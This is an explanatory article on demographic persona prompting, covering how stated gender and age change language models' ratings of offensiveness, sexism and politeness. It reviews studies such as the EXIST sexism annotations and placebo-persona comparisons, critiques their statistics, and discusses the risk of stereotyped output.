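# How Stated Gender and Age Change a Language Model's Ratings, and the Risk of Stereotyped Output

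## What a demographic persona prompt is and how its effect is measured

A demographic persona prompt is an instruction to a large language model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as a gender and an age. A large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Researchers and companies use these prompts when they want a judgment that may differ from person to person, for instance how offensive a comment is or how appealing a new toothpaste sounds. They treat the model's ratings as a stand-in for the ratings that people with those traits would give.

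Researchers also call the technique sociodemographic prompting. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a way to steer a model's behavior toward that of a specified group or person. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, describes a demographic persona as drawing on "statistical stereotypes" in the model. A model can imitate a 60-year-old woman only by using what its training text associates with 60-year-old women, which includes both accurate information and caricature.

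### One prompt, with and without a persona

The prompt below is adapted from one in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, who had models rate comments, emails and tweets. It is the baseline prompt because it contains no demographic descriptor.

```
Suppose you come across this comment on Reddit.
How offensive do you find it?
Comment: "Whoever wrote this article should look for another job."
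(A) not at all offensive
(B) slightly offensive
(C) somewhat offensive
(D) quite offensive
(E) very offensive
Answer: (
```

The demographic persona prompt is the same text with one line on top.

```
You are a woman. You are 60 to 69 years old.
Suppose you come across this comment on Reddit.
How offensive do you find it?
Comment: "Whoever wrote this article should look for another job."
(A) not at all offensive
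(B) slightly offensive
(C) somewhat offensive
(D) quite offensive
(E) very offensive
Answer: (
```

The added line contains the descriptors "a woman" and "60 to 69 years old". Since nothing else differs, a change in the rating must come from that line. But the gender or age may not be the cause, because almost any extra sentence can slightly change a model's answer. Some researchers therefore also test a placebo persona, made of traits that should not matter, such as a house number.

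### How the reply becomes a number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The prompt above ends with an open bracket so that the next token should be one of the five letters. Researchers can then get a rating in two ways.

One way to get a rating is to let the model write its answer. Orlikowski and colleagues took the first letter of the reply and converted it to a number. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) uses a template with an exact age, a gender and other traits, and asks for a line that gives a score from 1 to 5. A written answer is easy to collect, but it doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different one. The software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt may produce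 a C on one run and a D on the next.

The other way is to read the probabilities of the five letters directly, without sampling an answer, and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives option k the log-probability l(k), the rescaled probability is p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(j)), where the sum runs over all five options, and the mean rating is Σ k × p(k). Suppose the five options get 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05. The mean is then 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.20 + 1.00 + 0.25 = 2.95, whereas the most likely written answer is 3. Some companies do not release these probabilities, but researchers can approximate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used ten sampled answers per question for such models.

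The choice between these routes matters more for some models than for others. A base model has been trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer questions, and it is the kind most people use in a chatbot.

Instruction-tuned models often open with a pleasantry or refuse to answer, and the first token's probabilities are then a poor guide to the answer that follows. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the written answers to survey questions about public issues. The option letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer 66% of the time for the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2, and 13% of the time for the largest.

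Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tried eight ways of getting fixed-choice answers about political attitudes from ten newer models, and generated 32 million simulated responses. They also reversed the order of the options and replaced full answers with letters, neither of which ought to change an opinion. Among the larger models, first-token probabilities gave poor agreement across these versions, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the software allowed the model to write only a valid option, agreement rose to 0.74. Asking the model to state a probability for every option gave the best match to the spread of answers in real groups.

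A rating shift is the change in a model's rating when the researcher adds a descriptor to the baseline prompt. It reflects the descriptor's effect only if both prompts list the same options in the same order and the researcher reads both answers in the same way. Shifts of a few tenths of a point are also hard to compare between studies that use different methods.

### Whose gender and age?

A descriptor can sit in three places, and the sentences look almost alike:

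- The rater: "You are a 60-year-old woman. How offensive is this comment?"
- The person being rated: "A 60-year-old woman wrote this comment. How offensive is it?"
- The user who asks: "I am a 60-year-old woman. How offensive is this comment?"

What counts as a good answer depends on whom the descriptor describes. If it describes the rater, a shift in the ratings can be correct, because real women of 60 may judge a comment differently from the average reader. The shift can be checked against ratings from those women. If the descriptor describes the person being rated, the score usually shouldn't change. Two job applications with the same qualifications deserve the same score, and a model that marks one down because the applicant is 60 has discriminated. The right answer is less clear when the descriptor gives the user's own gender and age. A 60-year-old who asks about pensions wants an answer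 that takes her age into account, but a woman who asks what salary to request is not helped by a lower number than a man would get.

Strictly speaking, a prompt is a demographic persona prompt only if the demographic descriptor applies to the rater, as it does in most experiments on gender, age and ratings. The boundary is a little unclear. Lutz and colleagues found that some studies tell the model to think of a certain kind of woman and answer about her. Such prompts still try to get her ratings, but they read more like a description of her from outside.

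### Three questions about a rating shift

Any persona experiment raises three separate questions: whether the rating moves from the baseline, whether it moves toward the ratings of real people in the named group, and whether the model exaggerates or invents a difference between groups.

An invented example shows how the answers can come apart. Suppose a model and a panel of real people rate the same hundred comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5, with these averages:

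| Source of the rating | Mean rating |
| --- | --- |
| Model, baseline prompt | 3.0 |
| Model, answering as a woman | 3.5 |
| Model, answering as a man | 3.0 |
| Real women | 2.8 |
| Real men | 2.7 |

Adding the word "woman" to the prompt raises the model's rating by 0.5. This moves the rating further from real women's ratings, increasing the gap from 0.2 without the persona to 0.7 with it. The model also exaggerates the gender difference, since its ratings under the two personas differ by 0.5, while real women's and men's ratings differ by 0.1.

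If all three of the model's averages were one point lower and the human ratings were unchanged, the baseline would be 2.0, the woman persona 2.5 and the man persona 2.0. The woman persona would then be 0.3 from real women's average, compared with 0.8 for the baseline. A study that measured only group alignment, meaning how closely the model's ratings match the group's, would count this as a success. But the gap between the two personas would be exactly as wrong as before, and the woman persona would be closer only because it happened to raise the rating when the baseline was too low. A study therefore needs ratings from at least two real groups, as well as a baseline, to distinguish a persona effect that reflects real group differences from a shift that happens to go in the right direction.

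In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) found a result close to the invented case, using offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a woman raised their average rating by 0.039, while the women among the human raters averaged only 0.003 above the mean for all human raters.

Two groups can have the same mean rating even if one group's ratings cluster in the middle of the scale and the other's are split between the ends, so some studies measure the distance between whole rating distributions. A model can also match a group's average but show less variety within the group than its members really have, which is called flattening.

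### Who writes such prompts, and why

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) sort the reasons for giving a model an identity into four categories. First, some questions can be answered only by a member of the group, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. Second, identity is plausibly relevant to people's opinions on some topics, such as immigration policy. Third, some labeling tasks are partly subjective, such as judging whether a message is toxic. Fourth, someone testing a product may want a wider range of reactions.

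Labeling is the use closest to the Reddit prompt. Companies and researchers need many labeled texts to train and test software, but human annotators cost money and disagree with one another. An LLM judge, a language model that replaces them, is cheap, and giving it a persona is supposed to restore some of the disagreement. In *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas*, for example, Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether tweets were sexist while answering as a man or a woman, or as a member of one of three age groups.

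Simulating survey respondents is the use of persona prompts that has drawn the most public scrutiny. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organization, published its own test, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). It found that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and to portray some answers as nearly universal, which is a sign of flattening.

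A more favorable example comes from product testing. In October 2025, the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive reported on synthetic shoppers that rated ideas for personal-care products. According to *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026), the researchers compared them with 9,300 human respondents in 57 surveys and reached about 90% of the reliability of a human survey. The comparison used people's survey answers, not their later purchases. The score also reflects how shoppers in general rank products, so it could be high even if results for a particular gender or age group were poor.

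### The argument for the method

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case for simulated respondents, based on a study of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 was useful because it had many biases, each tied to a kind of person, rather than the single model-wide fault that most discussion at the time assumed. When a prompt describes a conservative older man, for example, the model produces the associations of conservative older men, and these change when the description changes. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the patterns of ideas and attitudes in a model mirror those in human subgroups.

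Argyle and colleagues also addressed the objection that people who write on the internet do not resemble the electorate. Let V be a vote and B a backstory, a short description of a person. GPT-3's distribution of backstories, P(B), reflects the wrong mix of people, but its predictions of how each kind of person votes, P(V|B), may still be accurate. They therefore took the backstories of thousands of real participants in a national election survey, had GPT-3 complete each one's vote, and averaged over the survey's mix of people instead of the internet's. They called the result a silicon sample.

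Simulated votes closely matched reported votes, with correlations of 0.90 for the 2012 presidential election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, even though GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. For 2020, the correlation was 0.94 among women and 0.95 among men, and it ranged from 0.90 among people aged 18 to 30 to 0.96 among those over 60.

These figures are weaker evidence for gender and age prompts than they look, because each backstory also gave the person's party, ideology and interest in politics. Once a model has been told that an American is a strong Republican, her age adds little to a prediction of her vote. Among independents, who have no party to base a prediction on, the correlation for 2020 fell to 0.02. The study shows that GPT-3 predicted the votes of women and men about equally well from a detailed description, but it does not show how well GPT-3 would have done with only the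 word "female".

Another early study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), described its simulated participants in less detail, varying only their surnames and titles. In three of its four experiments, the largest model reproduced what earlier studies had found in people.

Supporters also make practical arguments. One of the studies in *Out of One, Many* cost $29 to run on GPT-3, and Argyle and colleagues proposed using silicon samples to try out question wordings and pick hypotheses before paying for human participants. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* describes a 2024 review, led by William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University, which found that such proposals tend to cite speed, low cost, less risk to participants and more diversity. The diversity would come from having a model play people whom researchers struggle to recruit.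 In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, the economist John Horton argues that market research is essentially a prediction problem and that firms should consider simulating the effects of a decision before they make it.

Agnew's review opposed the practice, arguing that research with human participants exists to represent, include and understand them. The practice also has a practical problem. Argyle and colleagues themselves wanted algorithmic fidelity established for each model and topic before anyone relied on it, which requires human data, the expense the method is meant to avoid. The method saves money only if a model that passes the check on one set of questions can be trusted on the next. Whether this holds for gender and age has to be tested. The diversity argument depends on it most, because the groups that are hardest to recruit also have the least human data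 to check against.

### Stereotypes and two kinds of harm

A stereotype is a belief that people have some trait because they belong to a group. A model's output is stereotyped if it invents a difference between groups, exaggerates a real one, or ignores variation within a group. For example, if women on average rate comments as slightly more offensive than men do, a model that makes the gap five times as wide or gives every woman the same rating has produced a stereotype.

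Such output can cause two kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group badly, for example when a simulated panel makes women over 60 look easily shocked and a newspaper reports the result as their opinion. This misrepresents the group even if no individual woman suffers a material loss. Allocative harm occurs when a person loses a job, money or a service. A model can cause this directly by scoring an applicant lower for being 60.

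A persona prompt usually causes harm indirectly, through decisions based on its output. For example, a bank might drop telephone support because simulated responses suggested that older customers would not mind, and its real older customers would then have to manage without it.

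## Sexism labels from male and female personas in three age groups

A social media platform that filters sexist posts has to decide whose idea of sexism to use. If women and men, or people of 20 and 60, object to different posts, a language model used as the filter may match one group's view better than another's. A demographic persona prompt seems like an easy way to correct this. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues used 7,958 tweets that people had already labeled to test whether five models leaned toward any group's view and whether a persona changed that.

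### The tweets and their annotators

The tweets come from EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks), a recurring competition for software that detects sexism. The organizers collected English and Spanish tweets containing expressions that often belittle women, along with tweets containing more neutral ones (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of EXIST 2023*). They recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for hiring research participants. Six people labeled each tweet, one man and one woman from each of three age groups (18–22, 23–45 and 46 or over). Each annotator labeled about 60 tweets.

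The annotators had to answer YES if a tweet was sexist itself, described a sexist situation or criticized sexist behavior. A woman's complaint about a stranger's hand on her leg in the subway is therefore a YES. The label records whether sexism is present in the tweet, not how offensive the annotator found the tweet.

Women answered YES for 45.9% of tweets and men for 45.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.237). If men and women did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 24% of the time. Answers differed more by age. The youngest group answered YES for 43.6% of tweets, significantly less often than the 23–45 group (46.6%) and the oldest group (46.5%).

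Even the age difference may come from a few unusual annotators. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of tweets individual English-language annotators labeled YES ranged from 10.5% to 93%. If a test treats one person's 60 labels as 60 independent opinions, such personal habits can look like a group difference. An earlier paper from the same group, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025), separated the influence of the tweet, the individual annotator and the annotator's traits. Gender and age both had significant effects in a simple analysis that ignored the tweet and the individual annotator, but neither had a significant effect in the full analysis.

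EXIST therefore makes it hard to show that personas work. If gender and age hardly affect people's labels, a model that imitated the groups perfectly would barely change its own labels.

### The prompt and the models

Shortened and slightly reworded, the prompt for a female persona looked like this:

```
You are an expert linguist who detects sexism in social media texts.
Your demographic information:
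- Sex: female
Decide whether the tweet
- is sexist itself,
- describes a sexist situation, or
- criticizes sexist behavior.
Answer only YES or NO.
TWEET: [text of the tweet]
```

Two of the five personas gave a gender, three gave an age group, and none gave both. The prompts for age personas had a line such as "Age Group: 18-22" instead of the line about sex. The baseline prompt had no demographic information.

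All five models date from 2024. OpenAI made three of them, GPT-3.5 (the January version), GPT-4 Turbo (April) and GPT-4o (August). Anyone can download the other two, Mistral Small (22 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 billion). All five are far behind the models people use in late 2026, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern across the personas.

### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

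The share of labels on which two raters match is a poor measure of agreement, because some matches happen by chance. A program that answered NO to every tweet would match 54% of the women's labels. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. The program that always answers NO would score about −0.3.

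Suppose a woman, a man and a model label ten tweets. The woman answers YES for tweets 1 to 5, the man for tweets 1 to 4 and tweet 6, and the model only for tweets 1 and 2. The model and the woman disagree on three of the ten tweets, so Dₒ is 0.30. Their twenty labels contain seven YES and thirteen NO. Two labels drawn at random from these differ with probability 2 × 7 × 13 / (20 × 19) = 0.479, which is Dₑ. Alpha is then 1 − 0.30/0.479 = 0.37. The man also gives five YES labels and disagrees with the model on three tweets, so alpha between him and the model is also 0.37.

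Now suppose a persona changes the model's labels in one of two ways:

| Model | Tweets labeled YES | Alpha with the woman | Alpha with the man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1, 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| More YES labels in general | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Closer to the woman's view | 1, 2, 5 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Both changes raise agreement with the woman, and we can tell them apart only by agreement with the man. Adding tweets 3 and 4 raises agreement with him by just as much, because he labeled them YES too. Adding tweet 5, which only she labeled YES, lowers agreement with him.

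### Agreement with and without a persona

The table gives the alpha scores that Magnossão de Paula and colleagues found for gender. Each cell lists agreement with women first, then agreement with men.

| Model | Baseline | Female persona | Male persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.415 / 0.371 | 0.398 / 0.358 | 0.404 / 0.360 |
| GPT-4 | 0.365 / 0.325 | 0.401 / 0.360 | 0.372 / 0.336 |
| GPT-4o | 0.228 / 0.191 | 0.234 / 0.198 | 0.213 / 0.172 |
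| Mistral | 0.353 / 0.310 | 0.363 / 0.326 | 0.330 / 0.293 |
| Qwen | 0.378 / 0.345 | 0.372 / 0.337 | 0.382 / 0.347 |

Without a persona, all five models agreed more with women than with men. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues call this a gender bias, and it may be one. The gap could also arise if the women's labels were more consistent, since any reasonable rater agrees more with consistent labels. To check this, we would need to know how much the women agreed with each other and how much the men did, but the paper reports neither. It does report that agreement between women and men was 0.477, higher than any model's agreement with either group.

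The models showed no common pattern for age. GPT-3.5 and Mistral agreed most with the oldest group, Qwen with the middle group and GPT-4o with the youngest, while GPT-4 scored 0.421 with both younger groups.

Giving GPT-4 a female persona raised its agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401, and its agreement with men by almost as much, from 0.325 to 0.360. GPT-4 agreed better with men when it answered as a woman than when it answered as a man (0.336).

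The other models fit the same pattern. In all five, the persona that agreed more with women also agreed more with men. For GPT-3.5 and Qwen, this was the male persona. Agreement with women exceeded agreement with men by 0.033 to 0.044 in every cell of the table, whether the model had a female persona, a male persona or none. The personas changed how closely the models' labels matched people's labels overall, but the gap in favor of women stayed about the same.

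A change in how often a model answers YES could produce this pattern. Mohammadi and colleagues found in 2026 that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, answered YES for only about 15% of a set of EXIST tweets when it had no persona, while the majority of annotators labeled 39% of them YES. Any extra line in the prompt that makes such a model answer YES more often will bring its labels closer to those of both women and men, as long as most of the new YES labels fall on tweets that people also labeled YES. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues do not report how often each model answered YES, so this explanation is still a guess for GPT-4.

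The age personas were no better at matching their groups. GPT-4's 46+ persona had an alpha of 0.463 with people aged 18–22, while its 18–22 persona had 0.455. The 18–22 persona was not the best match for 18–22-year-olds in any of the five models. Naming an age group raised agreement with that group in nine of fifteen cases. It did so for all three groups with GPT-4 but for none with GPT-4o. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues list Mistral among the models that improved for every age group, but its agreement with the oldest group fell from 0.392 to 0.383 with the 46+ persona.

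GPT-4's 23–45 persona is the best evidence for a real change of perspective. Its agreement score with people of that age was 0.484, higher than the score between any two human age groups. It also agreed less with the youngest and oldest groups than GPT-4's other two age personas did. No other model had a persona that showed this pattern.

### Limits of the design

The prompt left little room for the personas to affect the labels. It assigned the model the role of an expert linguist, and experts are supposed to apply standards the same way whatever their sex or age. It also included the three-part definition as the standard to apply. The human annotators used the same definition, so the comparison was fair, but a definition is meant to reduce differences of opinion.

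Some evidence suggests that definitions also make models more consistent. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for eight OpenAI models on EXIST tweets. With a one-line instruction, the models' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 0.080, and adding a definition of sexism reduced it to 0.028. The scores varied across models, languages and prompts with or without examples, so this is only indirect evidence about personas. The expert role may have mattered less. In an exploratory test of smaller models in *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025), telling them to answer as a linguist improved accuracy only modestly.

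The way Magnossão de Paula and colleagues chose the prompt probably left the personas even less room to differ. They tested three candidates on twenty tweets and kept the one on which three models agreed most often. This is sensible for building a reliable classifier, but in a study of differing perspectives it favors the wording that leaves least to interpretation. A single subjective question, such as whether the reader personally finds the tweet sexist, would have given the personas more room to differ.

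The reported precision is also hard to believe. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data and recalculating alpha for each. They report that every interval was smaller than 0.001 and that all the differences they discuss were larger than this.

Other studies suggest much wider intervals. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, bootstrapped alpha for four pathologists who rated 50 tissue samples, and got an interval of 0.51 to 0.80. Intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of items, so the same calculation for 7,958 items would give a width of about 0.02. Wang and colleagues' interval for GPT-4o's accuracy score on 692 EXIST posts, 0.689 to 0.757, also shrinks to about 0.02 when scaled this way. The comparisons are rough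 because the tasks and measures differ, but they suggest the likely width is at least twenty times the reported one. It would be wider still because each annotator labeled a whole batch of tweets. The reported intervals may be so narrow because they describe the average of the 10,000 bootstrap results instead of the spread among them.

With intervals that wide, GPT-4's 0.463 and 0.455 are practically tied, as are GPT-3.5's 0.360 and 0.358 with men. The rise of 0.036 for GPT-4's female persona is more likely to be real. Every persona labeled the same tweets, so bootstrapping the difference between two personas would be a better test than comparing their separate intervals, but Magnossão de Paula and colleagues do not report this. The main conclusion holds either way, because if the small differences are noise, there is even less sign that the personas tracked their groups.

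GPT-4o's baseline scores contain a more worrying discrepancy. The same six people were grouped by gender and by age, yet the model's baseline agreement was 0.228 with women and 0.191 with men, but between 0.278 and 0.316 with the three age groups. A different way of combining their labels might explain part of the gap. If the gap comes from running the baseline twice, repeating the experiment changed GPT-4o's scores more than any persona did. The study also had no placebo persona, so even a reliable rise in agreement might not be due to the word "female".

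### Later studies of the same tweets

In *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism in Large Language Models*, Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025) gave the personas more scope to affect the labels by dropping the expert role, though they kept a definition of sexism. They had small versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 label each of the 7,958 tweets six times, to mirror the six annotators. They then correlated each model's share of YES answers with the annotators' share.

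Llama's correlation was highest without a persona, at 0.587. It fell to 0.413 with gender personas, 0.540 with age personas and 0.522 with both. Part of the drop may be an artifact, because Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues counted refusals to answer as YES. For Gemini, gender personas raised the correlation slightly, from 0.610 to 0.623, while age personas lowered it to 0.588. However, gender personas did not improve Gemini's match with either women or men separately. Without a persona, both models matched women more closely than men, as the five earlier models had.

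Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested richer personas, which also gave ethnicity, education and region, on 692 of the tweets. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 0.76 to 0.75 in English and from 0.75 to 0.77 in Spanish, changes too small to mean much in a sample of that size. The accuracy of the larger of two Llama models fell from 0.64 to 0.58 in Spanish. The researchers scored every persona against the majority label of the six annotators, so their test could show whether personas make a model a better annotator overall, but not whether they bring it closer to the persona's own group.

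If gender and age are poor guides to how someone labels sexism, a prompt that describes their labeling habits might work better. In 2026, Mohammadi and colleagues sorted the English annotators into three clusters, which answered YES for about 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets. Neither gender nor age predicted a person's cluster. Giving GPT-4.1 mini a description of each cluster raised the match between its labels and the cluster's own only from 60 to 63 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training a separate copy of the model on each cluster's labels raised it to about 80.

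Training a model on demographic information may also help more than putting that information in a prompt. Tahaei and Bergler (2025) trained a model on EXIST labels and the annotators' demographics, and it classified tweets better than standard models did, especially where annotators disagreed. Such a model can learn from the labels how much a trait matters, which it can't learn from a prompt that only states the trait.

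## Offensiveness and politeness ratings compared with placebo personas

The sexism study by Magnossão de Paula and colleagues had no placebo persona as a control. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) included one in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*. They had two models rate how offensive or polite a text was with a demographic persona, a placebo persona and no persona. In the 2025 revision, they report "notable influences" of gender, race and age. The placebo results support this for age in one of four comparisons, and hardly at all for gender.

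### Where the placebo control comes from

In a drug trial, some patients get the drug and others get a pill with no active ingredient, and only the difference between the two groups counts as the drug's effect. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to prompts in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*. They gave four models a cue that pointed to one of 30 countries, such as the country's name or a typical dish, which might reasonably change an answer about etiquette. They also used placebo cues that shouldn't change any answer, including a house number, a favorite planet and a favorite programming language.

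The answers of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied about as much with the placebo cues as with the cultural ones. Only GPT-4 came close to the expected pattern. In one case, an irrelevant detail changed Llama 3's answer to a question about a person who admired a neighbor's prized roses and picked them. When the prompt mentioned a learner of the programming language Groovy, Llama 3 assessed the sentence's grammar and rated it acceptable. When the prompt mentioned Java instead, Llama 3 assessed the morality of the act and rated it unacceptable.

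Mukherjee and colleagues tested cues about countries, not gender or age. Schäfer and colleagues borrowed the method to test both.

### The human ratings

Schäfer and colleagues took their human ratings from POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens built in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) to study how annotators' backgrounds affect their work. It contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people, recruited through Prolific to match the American population in sex, age and race.

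Two of its four tasks use ratings from 1 to 5. In one, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, mostly borderline cases, where Pei and Jurgens expected raters' backgrounds to matter most. In the other, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails. Some were originals from the energy company Enron, and others were versions participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Each person rated 50 texts.

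Women and men gave almost the same ratings. Women rated the comments 0.02 points less offensive than men did and the emails 0.04 points less polite. Only the difference in politeness ratings was statistically significant.

Age made more difference. Compared with the youngest group, people aged 60 to 64 rated the comments 0.31 points more offensive, while people in their late twenties rated them 0.19 points less offensive. Every older group rated the emails 0.08 to 0.31 points more polite than the youngest group did.

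As with the EXIST tweets, a few unusual annotators could explain part of the age pattern, because the regression did not adjust for individual rating habits and the 262 people who rated comments were split into age groups averaging only 26 people. Even so, there is more reason for an accurate model's ratings to change with a persona's age than with its gender.

### Three kinds of prompt

Schäfer and colleagues drew three human ratings for each text, which gave them 4,500 ratings of comments and 11,151 of emails. For each one, they wrote a persona that described the person who had given it. A slightly reworded example:

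```
You are a person of gender woman, race White, age 60-64,
occupation retired, education college degree.
How offensive is the text below?
Choose one label: not offensive, slightly offensive,
moderately offensive, very offensive, extremely offensive.
Reply with the label only.
```

The placebo persona replaced the first sentence with five irrelevant traits, whose values the researchers picked at random:

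```
You are a person of height 170 cm, zodiac sign Cancer, house number 45,
who enjoys sleep and whose favorite color is green.
```

Schäfer and colleagues used two versions of each type of prompt and averaged the results for each type. One baseline prompt had no persona, and the other described a person of any gender, race, age, occupation and education. For the demographic and placebo prompts, the second version began with "Imagine".

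The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

### Distance from people's ratings without a persona

Schäfer and colleagues first tested which groups' ratings the models matched most closely when the prompt named no group. For each human rating h and the model's baseline rating m of the same text, they calculated the distance |m − h|. They then used a regression to predict this distance from the annotator's traits, allowing for differences between texts and between individual annotators. A positive coefficient for a group means the model's ratings were further from that group's ratings than from the comparison group's.

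Neither model's ratings were significantly closer to those of one gender than the other. On offensiveness, GPT-4o's ratings were equally far from women's and men's, while Claude's were 0.03 points closer to women's. On politeness, both models' ratings were 0.05 points closer to women's. Schäfer and colleagues point out that this could mean that the models favor neither gender, or that women and men rate alike. Pei and Jurgens' results make the second explanation plausible, at least for offensiveness.

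The annotator's age had a significant effect for offensiveness but not for politeness. For both models, the distance between the model's ratings and the annotator's grew by 0.01 points with each year of age. The distance is therefore 0.5 points larger for a 70-year-old than for a 20-year-old, which is half a step on the scale. By comparison, it was about 0.2 points larger for Black annotators than for white ones.

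The half point is approximate because the coefficient is rounded to two decimals. Anything from 0.005 to 0.015 rounds to 0.01, so the gap over 50 years could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 points. Claude's gap is probably below 0.5. Its coefficient rounded to 0.00 with one version of the prompt and 0.01 with the other, so their average is below 0.01.

The distance also doesn't show direction. A model's ratings could be far from older annotators' ratings because the model rates comments as less offensive, because it rates them as more offensive, or because older people's ratings are more scattered. Pei and Jurgens found that people over 60 gave higher offensiveness ratings than middle-aged people, so the first explanation is the most likely, but Schäfer and colleagues do not report the direction.

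A mismatch between the scales may also contribute. The human annotators' scale ended at "very offensive", while the models' scale put "very offensive" fourth and "extremely offensive" fifth. If a person and a model both chose "very offensive", the analysis counted them as one point apart. This penalizes the model most for annotators who often use the top of the scale. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, though, because the politeness scales had it too. Older annotators also gave higher politeness ratings, yet age had no effect on the distance there.

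Whatever the cause of the age effect, a person's age does little to predict how far GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings will be from theirs. All the demographic traits together explained only 1.4% of the variation in that distance. Adding the particular text and annotator raised the share explained to about 32%.

### How much a persona changes the ratings

The second analysis compared each model's ratings with and without a persona. Schäfer and colleagues took the absolute difference between each pair of ratings, then averaged these differences for each trait. The average would be 0.18, for example, if 18 out of 100 ratings moved by one step and the other 82 stayed the same.

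| Model and task | Male | Female | Non-binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Claude, offensiveness | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Claude, politeness | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Male and female personas differ by 0.02 in every row, with the female figure higher in two rows and lower in two. The only large gender difference is the 0.29 for non-binary personas when GPT-4o rates offensiveness. Schäfer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that "male" and "female" are closer to the model's default. The figure comes from only 124 ratings, probably by about seven annotators, and nothing similar appears in the other three rows.

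The clearest age trend was in Claude's politeness ratings. The average change rose from 0.16 for personas aged 18 to 24 to 0.21 for those aged 40 to 44 and 0.26 for those over 65, with only small dips in between. GPT-4o's politeness ratings showed no such trend, nor did either model's offensiveness ratings.

Schäfer and colleagues report placebo results only for each trait value, such as each zodiac sign. Weighting these results by the number of ratings gives an overall placebo average for comparison. The last two columns of this table show the lowest and highest averages across the ten age groups and the twelve zodiac signs.

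| Model and task | Demographic personas | Placebo personas | Across age groups | Across zodiac signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.16–0.22 | 0.21–0.29 |
| Claude, offensiveness | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15–0.19 | 0.17–0.27 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Claude, politeness | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.17–0.20 |

Placebo personas, which stated a height, a star sign and a house number, changed both models' offensiveness ratings more than demographic personas, which stated a gender, an age and a race. For politeness ratings, the two kinds of persona had about the same effect on GPT-4o, and the demographic personas had a slightly larger effect on Claude.

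### Whether the influences are real

Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that the placebo changes were substantial, but they argue that these changes were about equally large whatever the trait value, whereas the demographic changes followed a pattern. This is reasonable, since random noise should affect tall and short personas alike, and a real age effect should show up as a difference between ages.

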